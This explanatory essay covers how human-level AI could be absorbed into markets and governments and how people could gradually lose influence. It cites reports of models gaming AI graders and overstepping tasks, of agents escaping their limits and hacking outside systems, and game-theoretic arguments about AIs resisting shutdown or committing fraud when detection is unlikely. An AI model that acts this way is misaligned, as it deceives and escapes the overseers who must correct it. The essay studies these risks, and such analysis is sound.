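# Human-level AI under existing economic and political incentives, and algorithms that set policy

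## What does it mean for an algorithm to set policy?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. If it arrives, firms and governments will want to use it. One view is that this would change little about who is in control. Companies would buy human-level AI to make money, just as they now buy software and hire staff, and ministries would run it under their existing budgets and laws. This is absorption, the adoption of AI by existing firms and governments under the incentives and laws they already face. An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for whoever is choosing, such as profit for a company or re-election for a minister.

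An AI system sets policy when the government routinely adopts its output instead of treating it as advice. A finance ministry might take its forecasts, its audit list and eventually its tax rates from software. Ministers would still hold office and sign decisions, but the software would determine much of what citizens pay and receive. This could happen without the software seeking power, as long as officials kept adopting its output. Some researchers fear that many such steps could add up to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in running them. One comparison is with the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has little need to tax its citizens' work.

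A model no more capable than a competent civil servant, used in a benefits office, is enough to raise both questions, though much of the argument in late 2026 was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi described many people coming to see strong pressures to hand the future over to such a system once someone builds it.

How close human-level AI is depends partly on how it is defined. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has long aimed to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In September 2026, the company said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, likely marked the start of it, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). A test by the research institute Epoch AI suggests otherwise. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable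 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including Astra's successor, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The test covers only one employer and one kind of work, but comparing a model with a competent employee is close to what "human-level" means, and it is a harder test to pass than most benchmarks.

### What a government can hand over

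An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, price, payment or rule. A programmer may write the software's decision rule, or the software may derive it from examples through machine learning. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, the legal scholars Mark and Morison (2025) prefer the term "algorithmic decision-making", which they use for any system that holds some or all of the authority to make a decision. They chose it to shift attention from the technology to the point where an output becomes an action. They also cite a House of Lords finding that government bodies have deployed AI most often for operational decisions.

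Delegation means giving a decision to a system, and it varies by what the government hands over and how much human review remains. The system may apply a rule to a case, set a number such as a price or a tax rate, draft the rule, or choose the goal that the rule should serve. If the system only advises, nothing happens until a person decides. In a decision with human review, the system's answer stands unless a person changes it, so an official who does nothing has in effect agreed. Without review, no official is responsible for checking the decision, and a citizen who objects has to complain or go to court. Laws often require human oversight, meaning that a person can review, change or stop a system's decision, but whether people do so in practice is a separate question that requires its own evidence.

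Imagine a city welfare office that helps 40,000 households with their rent. It could stand anywhere in this table.

| What the office delegates | Advice only | Decision with human review | Decision without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule to a case | Software flags a claim as doubtful; a caseworker decides it | Software refuses the claim; a caseworker has five days to reverse the refusal | Software refuses the claim and sends the letter |
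| Setting a number | Software suggests next year's rent ceiling; the director sets it | Software sets the ceiling each quarter; the director can change it | Software resets the ceiling every month from online listings |
| Drafting the rule | Software drafts a definition of "household"; a lawyer accepts or rewrites it | The draft enters the rule book on a fixed date unless a lawyer objects | Software amends the rule book as new cases come in |
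| Choosing the goal | Software sets out what the office could aim for; the council picks | Software ranks speed, accuracy and savings; the ranking stands unless the council overturns it | Software picks the aim and adjusts everything else to suit |

Suppose a mother of two files a claim while her brother is sleeping on her sofa for the winter. If the software only flags her claim, a caseworker calls her, learns that her brother is staying temporarily, and pays. If the software refuses claims by itself, she gets a letter and has to work out how to challenge it. The harm is real, but it is visible and falls on an identifiable person.

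An error in the rent ceiling, by contrast, can affect every household without making any individual decision look wrong. Suppose the online listings lag behind actual rents and the monthly ceiling comes out 10 euros too low. If all 40,000 households pay rent above the ceiling, they lose a total of 4.8 million euros a year and have nothing obvious to appeal.

Drafting rules can matter even more, even when the software officially only gives advice. Suppose it proposes that a household includes anyone who sleeps at the address for more than thirty nights, and a lawyer with forty such drafts to review that week accepts it. A claimant's brother who stays longer than that now counts as a member of the household in every similar claim, and the caseworker can no longer choose to ignore him. So knowing how much review a single decision gets tells you little unless you also know who wrote the rule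 behind it.

A policy determines in advance how the government will treat everyone in a given position. An algorithm sets policy when its output determines that general treatment and no person has separately chosen it. For example, refusing a single claim does not set policy, but refusing every claim that involves a lodger does if nobody in the office ever decided that having a lodger disqualifies a claimant. A system whose job is to apply rules to cases can therefore end up making policy by deciding the same kind of case the same way each time.

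When a council debates a benefit formula, votes for it and then has a programmer code it, the council has set the policy and the software just carries it out. One could argue that people always set the policy, since people bought the software, but this argument gets weaker the more the software's behaviour differs from what the council approved. Councillors who voted for "a risk score" did not vote to investigate people who move house often, even if the score turns out to work that way.

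Real agencies are harder to place in the table than invented ones because outsiders often cannot see which systems they run. Mark and Morison report that the Dutch public register lists only 5% of the AI systems that official bodies have reported, and that Britain's central register still had few entries years after its launch.

### Acting for someone else, and hitting the wrong target

Economists call the gap between what one party approves and what another does the principal-agent problem. It arises when someone (the agent) acts for you (the principal) but has other aims or better information. For example, a roofer knows whether your roof needs replacing when you don't, and earns more if you replace it. Government is a long chain of such arrangements. Voters rely on a legislature, which relies on a ministry, which relies on a local office, which now relies on a software supplier that may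 pay more attention to the terms of its contract than to the tenants.

Software need not have aims of its own to make this worse. The supplier has aims, and the contract turns them into a target that the software pursues. The information gap appears as well, whenever checking a piece of work properly takes nearly as long as doing it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) describes the problem inside OpenAI, where AI agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. (An AI agent is software that takes many steps in a row towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a database. The economist's agent is anyone who acts for someone else, so an AI agent can be both.)

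Principals cannot observe "fair and prompt help for people who need it", so they usually measure a proxy, a measurable target used in place of what they want. Suppose the welfare office promises a decision on every claim within ten working days. The software detects that incomplete claims cause most of the delays and starts refusing them on the ninth day. Families apply again, and the ten days restart. The office's annual report accurately shows that it meets its target on every claim, but a family with one missing payslip now waits longer for its money than it did before.

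AI agents are open to the same trouble because training rewards them for what someone can score. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which was not always what the user had in mind. This is one commentator's judgement from soon after the model's release, without a measurement of how often it happens, but one would expect this pattern when training rewards a proxy. Something similar could happen in markets if sellers each tell their pricing software to maximise profit. The programs might meet their targets through tacit collusion, keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement to do so.

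### Formulas, learned models and AI agents

An algorithm can set policy without using machine learning. Mark and Morison group the British Home Office's rule-based system for immigration decisions with the machine-learning model that Britain's welfare department uses to assess risk in benefit claims, because both help to determine what happens to a person.

A single line of code can set policy. Suppose a city council wants to give 400 euros a month to people on low incomes, and its software pays anyone whose income in the calendar month is below 1,000 euros and closes the claim of anyone above that. A cleaner who earns 600 euros every four weeks averages 650 a month, well below the limit. But she has thirteen paydays a year, so once a year two fall in the same month. Her income for that month is 1,200 euros, and the software closes her claim. The council never discussed paydays. Whoever wrote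 "income received in the calendar month" made the decision for every worker in the city on a four-week pay cycle, probably without realizing it. A clerk might have kept the cleaner's claim open, but the software will close every such claim until somebody finds the line and gets permission to change it. A law that covered only machine learning would not apply to this software.

With a fixed formula, somebody can find the line that sets the policy, but a learned model has no such line. If the office trains a model on past claims to predict fraud, the model learns from the frauds that investigators caught, which are a proxy for the frauds that took place. If investigators spent most of their time in one district, living there may raise a claimant's score. Somebody also has to choose the score above which the office opens an investigation. This cut-off looks like a technical setting, but choosing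 it is a policy decision, because lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 could put thousands more families under suspicion. Predictions can also change the behaviour they predict, because people respond to decisions based on them. This is called performative prediction. Once claimants hear that moving house raises their score, some will stop reporting their moves, and the data that made the model accurate will get worse.

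With AI agents, a single instruction can also lead to every kind of action in the table. An agent told to clear the backlog may start by deciding cases, notice that one form causes most of the delay, and stop asking for it. It has then rewritten a rule, although nobody asked it to. thezvi called this kind of mission creep common in GPT-6.2 Astra.

How much of this an agent could do unattended depends on the work and on how often failure is acceptable. The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to each AI agent's results to predict its chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. Fithian showed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026)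 that the scale is uneven, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), they put recent models at tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months, although most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Agents do less well on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives its agents an estimated 46% success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las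 tareas de investigación* (2026), the company conceded that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. For an 80% success rate, the writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the lengths shrink to around nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

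All of these figures come from software and AI research, and benefits work may be easier or harder. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. A second person can check whether a claim satisfies a clear rule, but deciding whether a rule is good or a goal is worth having takes judgment, and the models are worse at that. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were few judgment tasks, and the models are improving at them. Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

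## Why might human-level AI fit into existing markets and governments?

A new model can arrive within months, but a ministry that wants to use it still has to buy a product, retrain its staff and change its procedures. The best-known argument that existing markets and governments could absorb human-level AI starts from this delay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies and still count as "normal" in their sense. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

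### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that invention, application and adoption happen at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies build applications on it, and people and organisations then adopt the applications and adjust their work to fit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is an application, and adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

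A welfare office could take years to adopt a new AI model. Suppose a lab releases a model that reads payslips well. A supplier might take a year to build a claims system around it, and the office might take three more to train caseworkers, satisfy its auditors and rewrite procedures written for paper files. Narayanan also warns that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. A model that reads 98% of payslips correctly may be of little help if nobody can tell which 2% it misread.

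The other premise is that people can keep AI under control as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from what people give it the power to do. An office can let software draft refusal letters without letting it send them or touch the payment account, and staff can recheck a sample of its work every month. Banks treat new clerks much the same way. If auditing and limited permissions keep working as AI improves, people will do less of the work and spend more time specifying and supervising it. This premise relies on the first, because slow adoption gives people time to find out which controls fail.

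A lot of policy depends on whether the essay is right. According to Aalborg University, which assigns it in a course, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulation if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. However, a legal review in Jotwell points out that the essay's reasoning is not an argument against laws that address harms generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

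If the pace in METR's latest measurements holds, the length of the tasks that models can do will grow about a thousandfold in three years, while a slow ministry is still installing the system it chose at the start. The gap between capability and use would then be very wide, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies. This supports the first premise but also makes it less comforting, because unused capability can come into use quickly. A supplier can switch every customer to a new model overnight, and a minister facing a budget crisis can be persuaded to accept it. Electricity spread more slowly because people had to lay cables and rebuild factories.

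It is also hard to tell how slowly governments are adopting AI. American agencies already use AI to write regulations but do not say which regulations, according to an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Slow adoption is also less of a safeguard when the citizens an agency deals with already use AI. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, host Jordan Schneider says he filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. His guest Luukas Ilves, formerly the Estonian government's chief information officer, is optimistic about AI agents in government but expects a flood of AI-written paperwork.

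Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* tend to focus on superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and urges readers to take seriously how much superintelligent AI could change. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss advanced AI in their essay but leave out superintelligence because they consider the idea, as usually conceived, incoherent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* goes further and traces the expectation of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction, though that origin does not make it false. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is stronger for human-level AI, which might still need colleagues, permissions and a budget to get anything done.

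### Keeping to the law for the sake of trade

The economist Robin Hanson and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expect AIs to fit into existing markets and governments for a different reason, which allows AIs to have goals of their own. People with very different values live under the same laws, mostly in peace, because they usually gain more by trading with each other than by robbing each other. Hanson and Barnett think the same could hold for AIs. Their argument requires that AIs can advance their goals by owning and exchanging things, and that they stand to lose a lot by breaking the law.

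Barnett's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard illustration of a goal that no human shares. If it is about as capable as a person, theft and fraud are poor strategies, because someone may catch it and switch it off, which would end its paperclip production. If the law lets it own property, it can buy wire and machines instead. Barnett concedes that these incentives would not restrain an AI whose goal was theft itself, but he thinks few possible goals are like that.

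An AI's incentive to obey the law depends heavily on its chance of getting caught. Suppose an AI owns a million euros and could increase that by 20% through fraud, but would lose everything if caught. With a 30% chance of getting caught, fraud would leave it with 840,000 euros on average, which is less than it started with, but with a 10% chance, it would have 1.08 million. An AI that is better than its investigators at hiding evidence would therefore have less reason to obey, even under the same law.

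Most people also refrain from fraud even when they could get away with it, and opinions differ on whether AIs would. Barnett thinks cultures developed respect for property and contracts by trial and error because this helped people cooperate, so AIs that face the same problems should come to respect them too. The opposing view is that social norms work because people badly want to fit in, and that an AI without this motive would follow a rule only when doing so served its goals.

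*Nobody's Decision* (Heidelberg, 2026) describes AI agents that escaped the limits people had set for them and hacked into outside systems. Their behavior shows that such limits can fail, and it is evidence against assuming that AIs will obey a law just because it exists. It is a less direct test of Hanson and Barnett's argument, because the agents owned nothing they could lose.

Even if the argument holds, it suggests that people would live in peace but have little influence. Barnett expects artificial minds to capture most of the world's wealth. He thinks they would have little reason to attack people who no longer obstructed their plans, much as hunter-gatherers today seldom obstruct anyone's.

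### How rights could change the best choice

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model the case for trade as a game with explicit payoffs. They think existing law makes conflict more likely, because an AI is its developer's property and the developer may alter or delete it at will. If the AI's goals only partly match the developer's, the developer gains by replacing it, and an AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist.

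They model humans and AIs as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting an AI down or retraining it counts. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. So attacking is better for the AIs whatever humans do, and by symmetry it is better for humans too. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing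 only its own choice. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters.

Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. An alternative is to give them a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer to the AIs. Humans still use the AIs for human ends but treat them a little better, so the AIs get a payoff of 1,500 for obeying and humans get 3,500. The AIs now prefer obeying, because fighting back would bring them only 1,000, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, which would bring them 3,000.

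This peace is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack brings the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. That would leave humans with less than 2,999, and they would do better by ignoring the AIs, so no transfer works for both sides. The promise is also hard to believe, because every improvement for the AIs makes humans worse off and humans could take it back later.

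Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein consider an ordinary sale in which neither side can sue. If both keep their word, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If neither performs, each keeps what it had, worth 1. Both have a reason to cheat, so the sale never happens. If a court can enforce the deal, breaking it brings only 2, so each side does better by performing. A mutual promise not to destroy each other would not work as a contract, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

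To benefit, the AI needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could seize the computing time. It also needs the right to sue for damage, because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it to get better terms. Corporations, which are not human either, already have these rights.

A single sale worth 3 still looks poor beside an attack worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. If trade continues long enough, the choice becomes this:

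| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0; 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If humans trade, the AIs now do best by trading too. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, since what each side does depends on what it expects of the other.

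Under these payoffs, the more valuable trade is, the less the AIs need to trust humans. Let V be the total value of long-run trade to each side, and p the probability that humans will trade. Trading brings the AIs pV on average, and attacking brings them 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better if p is greater than 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is one half if V is 6,000 and one tenth if V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein think law also helps here, by giving both sides a shared expectation to coordinate on.

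Their model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and they suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. That is too optimistic if trade might stop. Suppose that after every trade, trading has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending for good. The two sides can then expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each side, which is less than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. With these payoffs, trading is worth more than attacking only if the chance of trade ending stays below 6 in 10,000 per trade. That condition might easily hold for billions of small sales, but it might not for a few large deals.

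Trade between people and AIs could end if people had nothing left to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then do best by seizing what humans own. They reply that people could stay useful through comparative advantage, which means giving up less other work than the AI would to do the same task. Suppose an AI can check 100 contracts or inspect 10 flats in an hour, and a person can check 1 contract or inspect 2 flats. The AI is better at both, but it could check 10 contracts in the time it takes to inspect one flat, while the person could check only half a contract in the time they take to inspect one. The AI therefore gains by paying the person to inspect flats. This works only while the AI's time is scarce. If running another copy of the AI costs less than a person needs to live on, the AI has no reason to hire anyone.

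Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, roughly human level with wide margins on either side, and accept that much stronger systems might need nothing from people. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the people studied had similar needs and abilities and, unlike AIs, could not copy themselves.

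Their proposal to give AIs contract and property rights is also hard to combine with Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for auditing and limited permissions. Auditing and limited permissions treat the AI as a tool that its owner can restrict or switch off, whereas contract and property rights work by taking some of that power away from the owner. A government that wanted both would have to decide which AIs to keep as tools.

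### Better decisions or better justifications

In government, the case for absorption depends more on what officials want than on what AIs want. An agency that gets human-level AI will probably use it for whatever it was already trying to do. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* applies this to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. To someone who believes that a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's programme, and that human-level AI is close, AI looks like an ideal way to carry out that programme. Someone who thinks officials also have duties to the law or the public would want AI to do other things. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* calls DOGE's vision of AI a way to consolidate power, but adds that a different administration could put the technology to better use.

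James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, and Nick Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2026 about whether AI would make government agencies work better. Caputo had described bureaucracy as society's way of "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". He argued that AI could improve all four functions and help outsiders scrutinise them, and he expected bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow with it.

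Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that Caputo models what agencies can produce but not what they are trying to achieve. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may help them write more persuasive reasons for decisions they would have made anyway. But both Broughel and Caputo reject the idea, which Broughel attributes to Séb Krier and others, that personal AI agents could replace shared rules by striking millions of separate bargains on people's behalf.

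Broughel's main example is how American agencies make regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant comment. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all reported that comments had led to some substantive change in final rules. But the process favours those who can pay, since big regulated firms have long dominated it.

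Writing a detailed comment on a proposed rule used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so officials could treat its quality as some evidence that the sender had a real stake and knew the subject. AI lets anyone produce comments of that quality with little effort. Broughel compares the result to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer so little that owners of good cars stop selling. If officials discount all polished comments, a small manufacturer that knows a rule will break its machines has less reason to spend a week explaining why. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the repeal of net neutrality rules in 2017 were fabricated.

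He also doubts that AI would make agencies easier to scrutinise, because the reasons an agency publishes need not be the ones it acted on. If a minister decided over dinner to protect a local employer, AI could produce 300 pages of careful analysis supporting the decision, and another AI could check every page without revealing the minister's real reason.

Caputo answers that Congress, the courts and the public could also use AI to examine agencies directly, and that officials who expect this scrutiny might make different decisions. He grants that a more capable government may not be more accountable, and that legal reform is probably necessary. His answer seems strongest where the evidence is already in the file. A court could use AI to find a comment that an agency overlooked, or to detect that the agency valued the same harm differently in two rules. AI could reveal much less about reasons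 the agency never put in the file, and somebody would still need the authority to act on the findings.

Even if every agency keeps its present aims, AI can change how much power the state has. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that surveillance and control could make the state despotic, or that it could lose legitimacy to companies and other groups whose AI makes them more effective than it is. They say automating officials' discretionary decisions is one way this could happen. A caseworker who can bend a rule for a family in trouble is a small check on the state, and an agency could remove that check just by pursuing its existing goals more efficiently.

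### Following incentives and serving people

An AI that follows existing incentives serves people only as long as those incentives reward it for doing so. Suppose software runs a bus company within its permissions and the law. It runs a route through town because residents pay fares to get to work. If most of them lose their jobs and stop travelling, while a warehouse offers good money for moving parcels, the software will cut the route and carry the parcels. The residents would then have no bus, even though an auditor would find nothing wrong with the decision. So someone who fears gradual disempowerment can accept that AI will fit into existing markets and governments and still expect people to lose influence, if what those institutions reward drifts away from what people need.

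## Could people lose economic influence even if every AI does its job?

The software running the bus company did its job, but the residents who lost their wages also lost their influence over where the buses went. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to an entire economy, and to culture and government as well, without any AI seeking power. Their argument has six premises:

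1. Markets, governments and other large institutions mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because institutions need their work and their thinking.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
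4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one institution makes it worse in others. For example, a company that gets rich by replacing its staff can lobby against rules that would protect them.
6. If several institutions drift far enough together, people lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

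The third premise matters most, because people's explicit influence depends partly on others needing them. A supermarket responds to a shopper's choices because she has wages to spend, and a strike works because the employer can't run the warehouse without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that labour's share has stayed around 60% for over a century. So the economy mostly makes things for people, and people can pay for them mostly because someone needs their work. In a parallel argument about culture, they say that an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that AIs pass on to each other could survive without human followers.

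None of the premises covers who gives the AIs their orders. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi defends the argument and says that the economist Tyler Cowen, in responding to the paper, assumed that people would own and therefore control the AIs. To address this, thezvi adds a seventh premise, that owners will let their AIs act without asking them first, because owners who insist on being asked will lose to those who don't. If so, a person could own a company and still have little influence over what it does.

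### Why employers might stop needing people

A wholesaler that sells fruit to supermarkets might have a manager approve every order, while a competitor lets software buy at any hour if the price is right. If the software is good enough, the competitor gets better fruit for less money, and the first wholesaler has to give its own software the same freedom or lose its customers. This can happen even if neither manager thinks it is good for the industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to affect investment and the choice of suppliers, and think that companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive.

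AI workers are also cheap to copy. It takes years to train a fruit buyer, but a company with one good AI buyer can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing, so investors have a reason to prefer companies that can grow without hiring. Taxes and labour law also make human staff more expensive, because employers must pay social security contributions and obey minimum-wage and safety laws. AI has few equivalent costs.

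People may stop learning a skill before AI has mastered it. A nineteen-year-old considering a five-year translation course has to guess whether translators will still have work when she finishes. If enough students guess that translators won't, the course closes, and agencies that run short of translators buy software that may be worse than the translators they could have hired. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It is a kind of performative prediction, because students who believe the forecast help make it true.

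Rising wages would not guarantee that people will keep their economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A government that tracked only wages might get no warning of the collapse, because wages could reach a record high shortly before falling to a record low.

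### Richer, but with a smaller share

How much people lose depends on what they own. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital, such as land, machines and software. AI then triples output and cuts labour's share to 10%. Households own half of all capital throughout, and the rest belongs to the state, endowments and companies that no person ultimately owns.

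| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| All income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Households' income from capital | 20 | 135 |
| Households' total income | 80 | 165 |
| Households' share of output | 80% | 55% |

Household income has more than doubled, even though wages have halved. But households' share of all income has fallen from four fifths to little more than half, so companies have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People may live better than ever while a growing part of the economy is devoted to other things, such as computing infrastructure for AI.

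Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. If the price of food, housing and heating tripled in the example, households that spent all their income on them could buy only about two thirds as much as before. They could struggle to pay for these necessities even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

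The total also doesn't show who gets the money. Suppose there are 100 households with equal wages, and ten of them own all the household capital. Income falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for each of the other ninety and rises from 2.6 to 13.8 for each of the ten. Most households therefore lose half their income while the economy triples in size, and this would happen even if people owned every machine.

### From companies without people to the production web

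In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an economy that no longer serves people. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, because each replacement raises profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, which ends up making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy could keep growing without producing anything people want.

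Such an economy could sustain itself if companies supplied each other in a loop. In Alexander's simplest case, one company makes mining robots from steel, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can keep trading and growing even when nobody else wants steel or robots.

Alexander doubted this would happen except by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people remain the "stockholders of last resort". But he worried about long chains in which each company serves the next slightly badly. If every link preserved 99% of what people originally wanted, 37% would be left after a hundred links.

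Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explained how an economy could drift without such an accident. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, so they get more of the measurable proxy and not necessarily more of what they wanted. At first they notice the difference and correct the proxy. As the economy gets more complicated, they have to leave the corrections to systems that also pursue something measurable. Eventually, people who try to fix the whole arrangement face millions of systems working towards their own targets.

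In a discussion with readers of the post, Christiano gave the example of an AI that does whatever it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. It might never kill anyone, and the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong in ways too complicated for people to follow. This AI does its job only in a narrow sense. Christiano was describing what would happen if people failed to make AI do what they intended, but he thought it more likely than not that they would succeed well enough to avoid a catastrophe. The second part of his post is less relevant here because it concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence.

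Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, added that it may not matter who takes each step. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he compares this to a group of people who reach a restaurant regardless of what any one of them does. Whoever is in front leads the way, and if someone wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up.

His main example is the production web, a network of automated companies that trade with each other and need nothing from outside. It begins when companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. Companies that automate less fall behind, so they automate more to keep up. The automated companies negotiate faster than people can, and they start dealing mostly with each other. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard for anyone to prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the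 companies' objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

In a second version of Critch's scenario, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries either copy them or lose significance. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards faster production, regardless of who provides it. If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not help much, because another company would take its place. He suggests reducing the competitive pressure as well.

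Christiano doubted that this could happen if each company's AI really served its shareholders, because an AI chief executive that saw disaster coming could tell the board. Critch replied that the board might already have told it to stop checking in, because meetings were slowing the company down. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but none would want to do so alone.

Whether people lose economic influence depends a lot on how much keeping them in charge slows a company's growth. Suppose a company that needs no human approval grows by 30% a year. If approval slows a competitor that starts at the same size to 29%, the faster company is only 17% larger after twenty years. If approval slows the competitor to 15%, the faster company is almost twelve times as large. Christiano thought the cost of preserving human values would be very small. Critch agreed about the long run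 but expected companies that ignored those values to gain a significant advantage early on. The effect probably also varies by industry, since an hour's delay matters more to a company that trades electricity by the minute than to one that builds bridges.

### Could people live from what they own?

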